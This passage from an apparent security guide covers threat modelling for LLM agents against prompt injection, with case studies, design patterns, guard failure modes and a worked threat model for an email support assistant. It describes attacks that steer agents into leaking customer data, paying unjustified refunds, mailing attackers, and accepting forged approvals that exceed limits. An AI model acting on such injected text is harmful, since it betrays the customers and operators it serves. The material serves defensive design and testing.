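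In an intermediate case, half of all assistants give way on 2% of attempts and the other half never do. The average rate is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds against an assistant chosen at random is only 43%. For a given average, differences between targets make the formula's answer too high, as probably happened with Opus 4.5.

An attacker who learns from each failure succeeds more often as the attempts continue. Willison describes a test of this in his newsletter *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Fourteen researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (persuading a model to break its own rules). They adjusted their attacks as they went and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success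 rates for most of them. Human attackers in a competition with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund beat all 12.

The 63% is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for any product. But a property that fails in any fraction of attempts doesn't hold "whatever the input", so it isn't an invariant.

Code can fail too, because a programmer may forget a case, and an attacker who finds it can exploit it every time. But the programmer can reproduce the failure, fix it and add a test to keep it fixed, whereas rewording an instruction to a model may only change which attacks work.

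Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce the number of attacks that reach the code, but the team should list them separately from the invariants. The team also shouldn't use a second model to enforce an invariant because, as NCC Group points out, attackers can manipulate that model too. NCC Group makes an exception for safe types, but ordinary code still has to check the type, because a model could pass on an injection labelled as a number.

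A login check is not enough either. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions somebody has authorised. The travel company's booking service has this problem because it checks only the customer's session.

### What Magpie promises and what it doesn't

Apache Magpie claims 36 security properties and disclaims 17. Maintainers had already documented 27 of the 36 in the project's files, and a maintainer confirmed the other nine on the record. Four of the claims show the format:

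| Claimed property | Conditions | Symptom | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action that changes something waits for the maintainer's explicit approval | The agent program's confirmation prompts are on | A change without a prompt | High |
| Magpie drafts email but never sends it | The maintainer uses Magpie's own mail programs | Mail goes out | High |
| The recipients of security mail come from trusted settings, never from a report | None | A recipient comes from a report | High |
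| Mail from private lists reaches only approved AI models | The maintainer has set up the privacy checker | An unapproved model receives the mail | Critical |

The third is almost the same as the support assistant's rule about addresses. A malicious reporter can still write "please copy in my colleague", but a violation is now easy to define.

The disclaimed properties are protections that someone might wrongly expect. Magpie calls the feature that creates the false impression a "false friend". Its disclaimers include:

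- **The model's obedience.** An instruction file may state that the agent never does something, but Magpie doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.
- **Containment by agent-guard.** This program inspects certain commands before they run. It does nothing about a command that reads the maintainer's private keys.
- **Inspection of outgoing data.** Another program limits which sites the agent can contact, but doesn't look at what it sends them. Data could leave through GitHub, which is an approved site.
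- **A limit on incoming mail.** A reporter can send as many messages as the mailing list's operator allows, so the *n* in the formula may be large.

Disclaimers like these save maintainers from arguing about the same report repeatedly, and they identify what a project must protect by other means. They could also become an excuse for neglecting real flaws, so maintainers need to word them as carefully as the promises.

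Some of the 36 claims depend on the model. When a maintainer pins Magpie to a tagged version, the installation should stop if someone has since moved the tag to different code. For Magpie itself, the agent performs this check by following written instructions, and no program enforces it. No program enforces the rule that settings can't weaken the safety rules, either. Magpie's maintainers admit both gaps, the first in the conditions column and the second only in the discussion of trust boundaries. By the definition used here, neither rule is an invariant. The first could easily become one, because a program can compare a tag with a recorded version.

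Another rule, that one set of instructions must not trigger another midway through a task, is also only a convention among the people who write the instructions. Magpie's maintainers say that no program would stop an injection that persuaded the agent to break the rule. They at least list this as a remaining risk and don't include the rule among their claims.

Magpie also records what happens when a check itself breaks. The program that runs commands from a fixed catalogue, the checker for shipped settings and the privacy checker all fail closed, which means they block the action. Agent-guard fails open if it hits an error, which means it lets the action through. The gateway that controls the agent's software containers also fails open by default when it can't control outgoing traffic, but it gives a warning, and maintainers can choose a stricter mode that fails closed.

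Failing open presumably keeps maintainers working when a guard has a bug, but it is riskier when an adversary can trigger the bug. Magpie assumes that a steered agent can write any command, which would include one that makes agent-guard crash. Because agent-guard is an ordinary program, injected text cannot persuade it, but it can mishandle unusual text. Magpie's history lists six items about command spellings or structures that agent-guard failed to handle. A team should record how every check behaves when it fails, and make the check fail closed wherever the invariant's severity is high.

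### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A team can base some invariants on general rules about which combinations of abilities are dangerous. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who can reach an agent with all three can make it fetch private data and send it out, but removing any one of them prevents the theft.

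External communication includes more than email. An agent can also leak data by requesting a web address, loading an image or offering a link for the user to click. The travel company's assistant can see trip histories and the app may display images, so the assistant has all three once it reads listings. Willison says that suppliers have usually fixed such flaws by blocking external communication, which leaves the assistant able to read both private and untrusted data. The company's invariant about images and links does the same.

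The trifecta covers only the theft of data. A listing that causes the assistant to cancel a customer's room doesn't need to send anything to the attacker. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) includes this kind of harm by widening the third ability. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
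- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a booking. A new session starts with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person or another reliable check must approve what the agent does.

One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and uses a customer's private information to make bookings. It keeps A and B and restricts C in two ways. The customer must confirm every reservation or payment, and the assistant can visit only web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it constructed. The second restriction is meant to prevent the attack in *EchoLeak*, where the model put private data into a web address.

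An agent can also change its pair of properties during a session. Meta describes one that starts with A and C, browsing the internet without private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. The switch must be one-way because, if the agent could go online again, a web page it had read earlier could make it send out what it found in those systems.

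Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because it went beyond data theft, but he soon updated *New prompt injection papers* with an objection. Meta's diagram marked combining A and C as safe, and he pointed out that an agent with no private data can still do harm if strangers' text can make it change things. For instance, an assistant that reads reviews and posts public replies could publish insults under the company's name. He also saw that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

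Meta describes the rule as a way to avoid the most severe consequences of prompt injection and as a supplement to ordinary precautions, such as giving each program only the permissions it needs. The rule doesn't cover false information in an answer or mistakes an agent makes when no one is attacking it. It works well as a first question about a proposed feature. The team's answer, such as "this session has no tool that sends messages", becomes an invariant that code can enforce.

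### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Customers want the travel company's assistant to read about hotels and then book one, so the company needs both halves of the feature. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

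| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if the attacker can write part of the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get one document wrongly classified |
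| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the value that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the task, and the program then handles the outside data | Corrupt data inside the program's fixed steps |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its final answer | Influence the first step, which the request still controls |

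Beurer-Kellner and colleagues study a booking assistant, a case that closely resembles Marta's, and match it with the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. In their example, a hotel's description might tell the assistant to always book that hotel, choose the expensive suite or copy the customer's data into the booking's comments field.

With the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a booking could go like this:

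1. A customer asks for a quiet hotel in Lisbon. The privileged model, which can use tools, reads only this request.
2. The privileged model asks for a search. A quarantined model with no tools reads the listings and reviews and picks a hotel.
3. Ordinary software stores the answer under a name such as HOTEL_1. The privileged model sees the name but not the answer.
4. The privileged model asks to book HOTEL_1. The software checks that the stored value is an identification number from the search results, then shows the customer the real hotel and price.
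5. The customer approves, and the booking service charges the card.

Marta can affect which hotel the quarantined model picks, but she can't add a second booking or fill in the comments field, because no model with access to the booking service reads her words. This satisfies the first invariant in the company's table, even if the quarantined model treats everything it reads as true.

If the app puts the quarantined model's description of the hotel into the shared chat history, the privileged model will read it when the user asks the next question. NCC Group recommends a similar design, in which ordinary code replaces such text with a placeholder before the trusted model sees the history. It also warns that the trusted model is a single point of failure. If an attacker can get text into anything that model reads, the design is no safer than a single model with access to every tool.

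The code-then-execute pattern takes the separation further. When a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the model writes a three-line program that reads the calendar, has a model without tools format the result, and emails it to an address fixed in the program. Someone can inspect these steps before the program reads the calendar. An injection in the calendar can change the email's content but not its recipient.

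CaMeL, from Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, implements this pattern. Willison called it a promising exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". Such designs make agents less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries a database to answer questions but can't read the results, so it can't judge whether they answer the question or whether it should try another query.

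### Lost usefulness, tired approvers and permitted harm

How much an enforced invariant reduces a system's usefulness depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss for most email and calendar requests, because the contents of an email should rarely decide which actions an assistant takes. For an assistant that sorts files, a fixed list of commands would remove most of the benefit of using a model.

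The travel company would be somewhere in between. If a listing says that guests must book family rooms by telephone, the privileged model won't receive that information and will try to book one online. The developers could have the quarantined model choose "online" or "telephone" from a fixed list, but only if they anticipate the need. They give up an assistant that can handle situations they didn't plan for, though Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees anyway. When a team can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm, Microsoft advises it to rethink the feature.

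Human approval seems to avoid this loss because the agent can propose anything, but people get tired of reviewing. Meta mentions users who confirm warnings blindly, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that even an alert user can miss data hidden in characters that don't appear on the screen. Reviewing an email by voice on a smartwatch is even harder.

Approval works better when the system requests it rarely and displays facts that the model can't alter. The travel company asks its customer for approval only just before payment, and shows the hotel and price from the booking service's records. Code can also remove invisible characters, which people can't reliably find, before anyone reviews a message.

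Meta hopes that oversight agents will eventually take over some approvals. NCC Group's rule against using models to validate models would forbid this. An overseeing model could lower an attacker's success rate considerably, so it may be a useful extra layer, but the formula applies to it too.

A team that relies on approval prompts should also check that they still appear. Several of Magpie's claims hold only while confirmation prompts are on, and its maintainers acknowledge that nothing detects when someone turns them off. Willison notes that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on three of its paid plans. Anyone running Magpie in Claude Code would need to find out which actions auto mode approves without a prompt.

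Harm through actions that the design permits is harder to prevent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant whose plan allows only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An attacker could still use an injection to make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Limiting the commands isn't enough if an attacker can choose their arguments.

The team can also write invariants for the details. The mail service chooses the recipient, and the booking service accepts only hotels from the search results, at the price the customer saw. Free text is harder to control because no simple check can distinguish a good summary from a misleading one, but the company can limit the data given to the quarantined model that writes it. If that model never receives the trip history, a listing can't make it reveal any.

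Some harm will remain. Marta may still win a booking that another hotel deserved, and the customer will approve it because the screen correctly shows her hotel and price. The threat model should record this as an accepted risk or specify another remedy, such as a ranking that doesn't use the text of listings.

### From an invariant to a test

An invariant enforced by code needs no real model for its main test. For the rule about email addresses, a tester can replace the model with a few lines of code that always produce the worst output:

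1. Create a test customer whose account has the address anna@example.com.
2. Send in an email that asks for a reply to thief@example.net.
3. Have the stand-in for the model request a reply to the thief's address.
4. Check that the mail service either refuses or writes to Anna.
5. Repeat with the address in other places, such as the copy field, an attachment or the middle of a name.

The test gives the same result every time and takes less than a second, so the team can run it after every code change. It also remains valid when the company buys a new model, because it assumes that the attacker fully controls the model.

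A test with the real model instead estimates how often attacks on the model succeed. An attack with a 1% success rate fails 300 times in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that sees no attack succeed in 300 attempts therefore can't be very sure that the rate is below 1%, even if the attempts are independent and as clever as a real attacker's.

Other invariants concern permissions, which a program can check without running the assistant. For the travel company, the program would read the settings and report an error if the quarantined model had any tools or if the assistant's account could issue refunds. Magpie has a similar check. Whenever someone proposes a change to the shipped settings, it compares them with an approved baseline and a set of rules that must always hold. It can't detect a change that a maintainer makes only on their own computer, and Magpie disclaims protection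 in that case.

The symptom can also trigger an alarm in the running product. For example, a program can search the mail log every few minutes for replies sent to an address that isn't on the customer's account. This won't prevent the first violation, but it may prevent later ones.

Groovy's maintainers keep its properties in a machine-readable file, with separate fields for the condition, violation and severity. A security scanner can use the file to sort its findings. By default, it sets aside any finding that depends on something the maintainers never promised. If it is unclear whether they promised it, the scanner must pass the finding to a person.

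The list of promises and disclaimers should also be tested. Magpie's maintainers worked out how the draft threat model would have handled about 40 past reports and code changes, without knowing the original outcomes. Under three parts of the draft, they would have dismissed problems that the project had fixed. One disclaimer, for example, covered a policy file that the agent could once edit, which would have let it widen its own powers. The maintainers narrowed all three parts, and two more after a further review.

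## A brief threat model worked through for an email-reading assistant

The shop and figures in this example are invented. The shop's support assistant uses the help pages to answer questions, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $50. It currently chats only with customers who have logged in to the website. The team wants it to read email sent to the support address too, and has set aside an afternoon for a threat model.

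The feature is realistic. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) lists refunds and billing disputes among the tasks companies already give to AI agents. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had set to start work on any incoming email. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that security researchers got a customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio to release complete customer records. Microsoft then patched the flaw.

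### Mozilla's and GitLab's short formats

Mozilla's *Rapid Risk Assessment* is a meeting that normally lasts about 30 minutes and never more than 60. Most have only two participants, a risk analyst and someone who knows the service, and more than four or five would slow it down. They fill in a shared document in five steps:

1. **Metadata (1 minute).** They record the service and its owner. If the owner is unclear, the analyst asks who would decide to turn the service off in an incident.
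2. **Service notes (5 minutes).** The owner explains how the service works, and the analyst restates it until the owner agrees.
3. **Data dictionary (5 to 10 minutes).** They list all the data the service can touch, including data it never stores, and classify each type by sensitivity.
4. **Threat scenarios (5 to 10 minutes).** They ask what would happen if all the data became public, was wrong or was unavailable. They rate the effect on reputation, productivity and finances. Mainstream news coverage, for example, counts as the maximum impact on reputation.
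5. **Recommendations (5 minutes).** They list what to do and how much each item would help.

To save time, participants don't record types of attacker. They also spend little time on likelihood or existing controls, and the analyst cuts off any discussion of fixes after a minute. If an impact is high or maximum, Mozilla advises the analyst to propose a fuller threat model and a penetration test.

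The shop's threat model needs to include attackers, because the new feature barely changes the data dictionary and mainly affects who can write to the assistant. The team therefore takes the questions about ownership, data and worst cases from Mozilla, and the other steps from GitLab.

In GitLab's shortest guide, a team draws a diagram of the feature, then marks the sources of untrusted input and the trust boundaries. The team takes an attacker's perspective, assumes the worst and puts the most likely and damaging threats first. It then opens an issue for each threat, with a named person and a due date. GitLab's staff now usually have an AI agent prepare the first draft, but the feature team must remove false alarms and add missing threats before security engineers review it.

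It helps to bring a few example threats to the first session. The Ministry of Justice's *Threat Modelling of MoJ Forms* (2023) reports that a British government team that started from a blank page found its first session gruelling, but also warns that people can get stuck on the first example.

### Scope and adversaries

The team begins with a statement of scope:

> The assistant will read email sent to the support address and reply to it. Farah, the support manager, owns the feature and can switch it off. The assistant can access our help pages and the names, home addresses and orders of 30,000 customers, and it can issue refunds of up to $50. We are leaving out the website chat, dishonest staff, and break-ins at our mail provider or the model's supplier.

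It then describes three adversaries:

| Adversary | Access | Abilities and knowledge | Goal | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent customer | A real account with real orders | Persuasive, and has read the refund policy | Keep the goods and get the money back | The price of a few orders |
| Stranger who emails the address | Can send any text, but has no account | Can copy a published injection and forge a sender's address | Other customers' details, or money | Almost nothing per email |
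| Someone controlling a customer's mailbox | Can send and read email as that customer | Knows the customer, or bought a stolen password | The customer's home address or refunds | A few hours |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include two similar systems in their case studies, an email assistant and a shop chatbot. They say the email assistant's user has nothing to gain by attacking it, so the danger comes from other people's messages. The chatbot reads only internal documents, so they worry mainly about what the customer types. The invented shop has both problems, because anyone who sends an email is using the assistant and may also be a stranger.

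The fraudulent customer may not need a technical trick. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates shoppers who try to talk a retail support agent into something its written policy forbids. The shoppers can't see the policy. They adapt to the agent's replies, plead urgency or claim another employee has already approved the request. In one scenario, the shopper wants a refund as a new gift card sent to an outside email address.

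Averaged over six models, the failure rate was 17.53% higher under these attacks than under four earlier attack methods. It rose by a further 17.01% when the shopper began with an unrelated honest request. Two defences reduced failures by only 8.35% to 9.41% on average. Some of these failures were honest requests that the agent didn't complete, so the figures don't measure how many forbidden refunds a shop would pay. They are still a good reason not to rely on the model to enforce the refund policy.

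The third adversary might be a former partner who still knows the customer's email password and wants to find out where the customer has moved. Checks on the sender's address won't help, because the email comes from the customer's own mailbox.

### The trust-boundary table

The team fills in one row for each flow across a boundary in the draft design, using the columns of the travel company's table.

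| Flow | Who controls the data | Trusted for | What the receiver can do with it | Check in the draft | How we know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to prompt | Anyone who knows the address | Nothing | Look up any order, request a refund, write a reply | Spam filter | Documented |
| Help pages to prompt | Shop staff | The shop's policies | The same | Staff login | Tested |
| Order record to prompt | The shop's systems, but customers write the delivery note | Prices, dates and status, but nothing in the note | The same | None on the note | Documented |
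| Assistant to refund service | The least trusted author in the prompt | Nothing, once the prompt contains an email | Pay out money | $50 limit | Tested |
| Assistant to mail service | The least trusted author in the prompt | Nothing, once the prompt contains an email | Send any text to any address | None | Guess |

The team is surprised to see "Look up any order" in the first row. In the website chat, the page supplies the logged-in customer's account number, so nobody had noticed that the order service would accept any other number. An email arrives without a login, and the draft design lets the model use the message to work out whose orders to fetch.

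### A change to the refund step

In the draft, one model reads the email, finds the order, decides whether the customer deserves a refund and sends the payment request to the refund service. A developer suggests adding a filter that detects prompt injection.

The team estimates that the support address will receive 20,000 emails a month and that one in 10,000, or two a month, will be hostile, meaning written to take control of the assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on attacks that people had written against a simulated email assistant. Text classifiers set to flag fewer than 5% of harmless messages caught 60 to 68% of the attacks. A similar filter that flagged 5% of the shop's harmless emails would stop about 1,000 of them a month and catch one or two hostile ones. A language model acting as a judge caught 99.4% of attacks in the same study, but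 the shop would still need a safeguard for any that got through.

The team instead applies the lowest-trust rule to the model's privileges, as David C also recommends, so a model that has read a stranger's email can't issue refunds. The new design works like this:

1. The mail service checks that the sender's address is genuine and looks for a matching customer account. If it finds none, the assistant can use only the help pages.
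2. The model reads the email. It can ask for orders on the matching account but not on any other.
3. If the customer wants a refund, the model passes on an order number and nothing else.
4. The refund service reads the order record itself. It pays if the warehouse has scanned a return, the courier has reported the parcel lost or the shop has charged twice. Otherwise, a member of staff decides.

The fourth step must name the fields because outsiders can write in some parts of an order record. In a case study from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), the attacker put a forged approval from a manager in an order's customer note. One agent accepted it and exceeded a $100 limit on store credit, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused. If the shop's refund service read the delivery note, its check on the order record could fail in the same way.

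The change makes the assistant less useful. A customer whose lamp arrived broken must now wait for a person, because no field in the record shows the damage.

### Four invariants

The team writes four invariants, each enforced by ordinary code:

| Invariant | Symptom of a violation | Where enforced |
|---|---|---|
| 1. After an email, the refund service pays only if a return scan, a courier's loss report or a double charge justifies it | An automatic refund on an order with none of the three | Refund service |
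| 2. Automatic refunds go to the card that paid, and total no more than $50 per customer in 30 days | Money on another card or a gift card, or a total above $50 | Refund service |
| 3. A reply goes only to the address that the email came from | A reply to any other address | Mail service, which fills in the address |
| 4. After an email, the assistant can see only orders on the sender's account, without home addresses | The assistant receives another customer's order, or any home address | Order service |

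The second invariant resolves an ambiguity in the original design, where "refunds up to $50" could mean $50 per request, which would let a customer get more by asking ten times. GitLab similarly warns its staff about free trials and computing time, because people look for ways to collect them in bulk.

The third protects against misuse of the reply-to address. An email can carry a reply-to address separate from the sender's, and most mail programs send replies there. A stranger could forge a customer's address as the sender, put their own in the reply-to field and ask about "my last order". Even if the forgery got past the check on senders, the mail service would send its answer to the real customer.

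The third and fourth also limit what an injection can achieve. Even if it gives an email's sender complete control of the model, the sender can receive information only about their own account.

### Ranking the threats twice

None of these rules exists in code yet. The shop wants to launch on 2 March, and its developers have time to build only two of the fixes by then, so the team ranks the threats to the draft design.

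Mozilla's *Assessing Security Risk* gives the usual formula, risk = impact × likelihood. For a quick version, the team uses the Ministry of Justice's scale, which scores impact and likelihood from 0 to 3. An impact of 3 is critical. A likelihood of 1 means an attack is highly unlikely, 2 means it could happen, and 3 means someone will probably attempt it.

| Threat | Impact | Likelihood | Product | Rank by product | Rank by impact |
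|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers make false refund claims | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Someone floods the address and delays real customers | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| An email makes the assistant reveal other customers' orders | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Someone in a customer's mailbox learns their home address | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Someone tricks the assistant into an embarrassing reply and posts it online | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

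When threats have equal impact, the team ranks them by the product. It puts the leak of orders above the mailbox threat because the leak could affect more people.

The mailbox threat would cost the shop almost nothing, but it could put the customer in danger. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), which scores threats to AI assistants, rates financial, operational, safety and privacy effects separately and takes the highest as the impact. This works well here because averaging in the low financial cost would understate the danger to the customer.

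If the developers ranked threats by likelihood times impact, they would spend the time before launch on false refund claims and floods, and the shop would go live with the leak unfixed. Microsoft recommends ranking by impact alone and using likelihood to choose the response. It makes this argument about products used on a massive scale, where multiplication makes severe but rare failures look safe to ignore. The small shop has the same problem. One hostile email in 10,000 means 24 attempts a year, even though that rate sounds "highly unlikely". If the team scored the chance of an attempt, as the ministry's top score suggests, the leak would get 3 × 3 = 9 and come first.

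Rough costs show why more precise multiplication wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose one email in 100 makes a false refund claim, and the draft assistant pays half of those 200 claims at an average of $30. The shop loses $3,000 a month. Suppose also that a leak would cost $200,000 and each hostile email succeeds with probability *p*. The expected monthly cost of leaks is then:

2 × p × $200,000 = $400,000 × p

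At Opus 5's 0.2% attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, this is $800, so false claims rank first. At Opus 4.5's 4.7% rate, it is $18,800, and the leak ranks first. The order changes at 0.75%. The team doesn't know *p* for its own assistant, and it could change whenever the shop changes models or an attacker finds a new method. Mozilla notes that likelihood changes quickly, while impact usually stays the same until somebody redesigns the service or adds a large feature.

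Microsoft's rule is the better guide for this launch. The product of likelihood and impact is still useful for comparing threats of equal impact, such as false claims and floods, especially when the shop can count how often each happens.

### Owners and accepted risks

The team then uses likelihood to choose each response. Microsoft suggests that people can handle rare but severe failures, while frequent ones need automatic controls. If a tenth of the shop's emails ask for refunds, staff would spend 100 hours a month reviewing 2,000 requests at three minutes each. Requests to confirm a home address are rare, so staff can call the customer at the number on the account.

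| Threat | Response | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of other customers' orders | Build invariants 3 and 4, and alert Ruth when the order service refuses a request | Ruth, orders developer | 2 March |
| Home address revealed to someone in the mailbox | Build invariant 4, and have staff telephone about addresses | Ruth, with Farah for the calls | 2 March |
| False refund claims | Keep email refunds off until invariants 1 and 2 work | Owen, payments developer | 30 April |
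| Floods of email | Limit how many emails the assistant answers per sender and per hour | Owen | 30 April |
| Embarrassing replies | Accept | Farah | Review in June |

The assistant can therefore launch on time, but without refunds by email. Invariants 3 and 4 take up the two available slots, and staff keep handling refund requests until Owen finishes the other two invariants.

Ruth's alert is based on David C's point about monitoring. An attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, and a refused request may reveal an early one. With only two hostile emails expected each month, a person can look into every alert.

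While working on the mailbox threat, Farah notices that the shop's order confirmations include the customer's full address. Someone with the customer's password could read the address in an old confirmation, so Invariant 4 would have little effect on its own. She adds a task to remove the address from future confirmations, though the shop can't recall the ones it has already sent.

The team accepts three risks and writes down why:

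- **A customer may return an empty box.** The warehouse's scan would justify a refund, but invariant 2 limits the loss to $50 per customer in 30 days. Checking every box would cost more.
- **Someone who controls a mailbox can ask about that customer's orders.** The shop can't distinguish this person from the customer by email, and most customers would dislike having to log in just to ask where a parcel is.
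- **A sender may get the assistant to write something silly.** Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this a "screenshot attack". The reply goes only to the person who caused it, and Farah can apologise publicly if it spreads.

### Forwarded messages

The team can't decide what to do when a customer forwards a suspicious message and asks, "Is this really from you?" The customer is genuine, but a scammer may have written most of the email. None of the four invariants would stop the assistant from replying that a fake payment request is real. The customer would probably believe the reply because it comes from the shop.

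If one email in 400 is a forwarded scam, the assistant will receive 50 a month. It would mislead about one customer a year at an error rate of 0.2%, and ten a month at 20%. Published injection rates are a poor guide here because a scam only has to look like a message from the shop and doesn't need to give the model any instructions.

For now, staff will answer these emails. The team plans to test whether the assistant could take over, using a test based partly on Abdelnabi and colleagues' competition, in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant and received feedback after each attempt. A model trained to resist injection had let through fewer than 5% of attacks on earlier benchmarks, but it let through 32% of attacks from the competition. The shop's testers should therefore write their own scams and revise them after seeing the assistant's replies.

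The testers will use a copy of the assistant with invented customers and a mail service that records replies without sending them. They will forward 300 scams and 300 genuine messages from the shop. The test includes genuine messages because an assistant that called every message a scam would be safe but useless. Hashemi Rad and colleagues similarly pair attacks with honest requests, so that an agent can't do well by refusing everything.

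Farah sets the pass mark before the test begins. The assistant must not call any of the 300 scams genuine, and it may reject no more than 15 of the genuine messages. By the earlier arithmetic for 300 attempts, an assistant that misjudges 1% of scams would rarely pass. At 50 forwarded scams a month, that error rate would mislead one customer every two months, which is the most Farah will accept. If the assistant fails, her staff will keep answering these emails.

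## Keeping the table and the invariants current

A threat model becomes misleading when the system changes and nobody updates the document. Some changes are hard to miss because a developer has to write code for them, such as a connector that lets the invented shop's email assistant read a courier's tracking messages. Others leave no trace in the code. Before Christmas, a manager might raise the automatic refund limit from $50 to $200 on a settings page. The diagram and the list of adversaries would stay the same, but a dishonest customer could take four times as much.

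*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that suppliers of hosted models can change the weights, safety policies and serving equipment while customers keep using the same address and version name. It cites a case in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests. Prompts and retrieved documents change too, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that all of these can alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to its code. Someone who reviews only code changes would miss them.

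When the shop adopts a new model, the four invariants still hold because ordinary code enforces them whatever the model writes. The ranking of threats may change, because the expected cost of a leak depends on how often injections succeed against the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends treating every model update as a security event, especially when the application has tools or private data. It also recommends testing each update to a retrieval index for poisoning and permission errors.

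Assumptions that nobody wrote down are the hardest to keep current. The shop's team assumed that every email starts with an empty context, so a hostile message can affect only one reply. They didn't record this because they hadn't thought of it as a choice. In its *Threat Modeling Guide*, W3C asks groups that develop web standards to record their assumptions, the responsibilities they leave to others and any remaining risk.

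### Four questions for each change

Trail of Bits gives its clients a long report and doesn't expect them to maintain all of it. While a system is still changing, it recommends keeping four things up to date:

- trust zones;
- threat actors;
- connections between trust zones, but not those between individual components;
- assumptions that affect security.

Once the system is stable, the team also revisits the components, the threat actor paths, the sensitive data and the types of security control. Trail of Bits suggests recording how the team dealt with each risk and why. The record helps when someone later wants to remove an inconvenient check.

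For each proposed change, the team asks whether it adds any of the following:

| Does the change add... | If so, the team... |
|---|---|
| a component, such as a service or an outside integration? | puts it in a trust zone, lists its data flows and works out who could reach it |
| a trust zone, such as a new network segment? | moves any components that now belong there and updates their connections |
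| a threat actor, such as a new user role? | lists the zones and components that the actor can reach |
| a connection that crosses a trust boundary? | records its encryption and login checks, and who has access to its starting point |

The team then checks whether each new connection breaks an earlier assumption, what controls protect it, and whether it gives anyone new access or privileges.

The questions in the table cover only new components, zones, actors and connections, so they don't cover changes such as raising the refund limit or replacing the model. The shop therefore adds another question: "Does this change what an existing part may do, or which model we use?"

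### The email assistant gains a memory

In September, the shop's developers propose giving the assistant a memory. After each email or website chat conversation, the model would write a short note about the customer. The assistant would read the note when that customer next got in touch, so someone with a broken lamp wouldn't have to explain the problem twice.

The memory store is a new component, but it would sit on the same internal network as the order service, behind the same administrator accounts, so by Trail of Bits' test it belongs in the existing trust zone. It also adds no user role. However, a customer may forward a scammer's message, and the model may copy part of it into a note. The scammer's words could then affect conversations for months, so the team adds "author of a forwarded message" to its list of adversaries.

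On a network diagram, the new connections don't cross a trust boundary. But the team already treats the point where text enters the prompt as a boundary, so it adds three rows to its table:

| Flow | Who controls the data | Trusted for | What the receiver can do with it | Check in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant to memory store | The least trusted author in the conversation | Nothing | Keep text for later conversations | None |
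| Memory store to email prompt | Anyone whose words shaped an earlier note | Nothing | Look up the customer's orders, request a refund, write a reply | Notes come only from the customer's account |
| Memory store to chat prompt | Anyone whose words shaped an earlier note | Nothing | Issue refunds of up to $50 | Notes come only from the customer's account |

The chat row contradicts the original scope statement, which left out the website chat. Leaving it out was reasonable while the chat and the email assistant shared no data. With a shared memory, an email can influence what the assistant does in the chat, where the stricter refund rules for email don't apply. The team has to add the chat to the threat model.

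It then checks the proposal against each invariant:

| Invariant | Effect of the proposed memory |
|---|---|
| 1. After an email, the refund service pays only if a return scan, a courier's loss report or a double charge justifies it | A customer emails that a manager has promised a refund, and the model saves this as a note. A week later the assistant reads the note in the chat and pays |
| 2. Automatic refunds go to the card that paid, and total no more than $50 per customer in 30 days | None, because the refund service does the arithmetic |
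| 3. A reply goes only to the address that the email came from | None, because the mail service fills in the address |
| 4. After an email, the assistant can see only orders on the sender's account, without home addresses | A customer types her new address in the chat, and the model saves it. Her former partner, who knows her email password, asks the assistant where her next parcel is going |

The automated tests for invariants 1 and 4 would still pass, because the refund service would still reject an unjustified refund after an email and the order service would still withhold home addresses. The tests cover only the routes that existed when the team wrote them, so passing them all doesn't show that a feature added later is safe.

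The team could reword both invariants, but it changes the memory instead. The store will accept only choices from fixed lists, such as the customer's language and whether they like short or long replies. It can also hold the number of an earlier support ticket, which staff can open but the model can't. Two new invariants follow:

| Invariant | Symptom of a violation | Where enforced |
|---|---|---|
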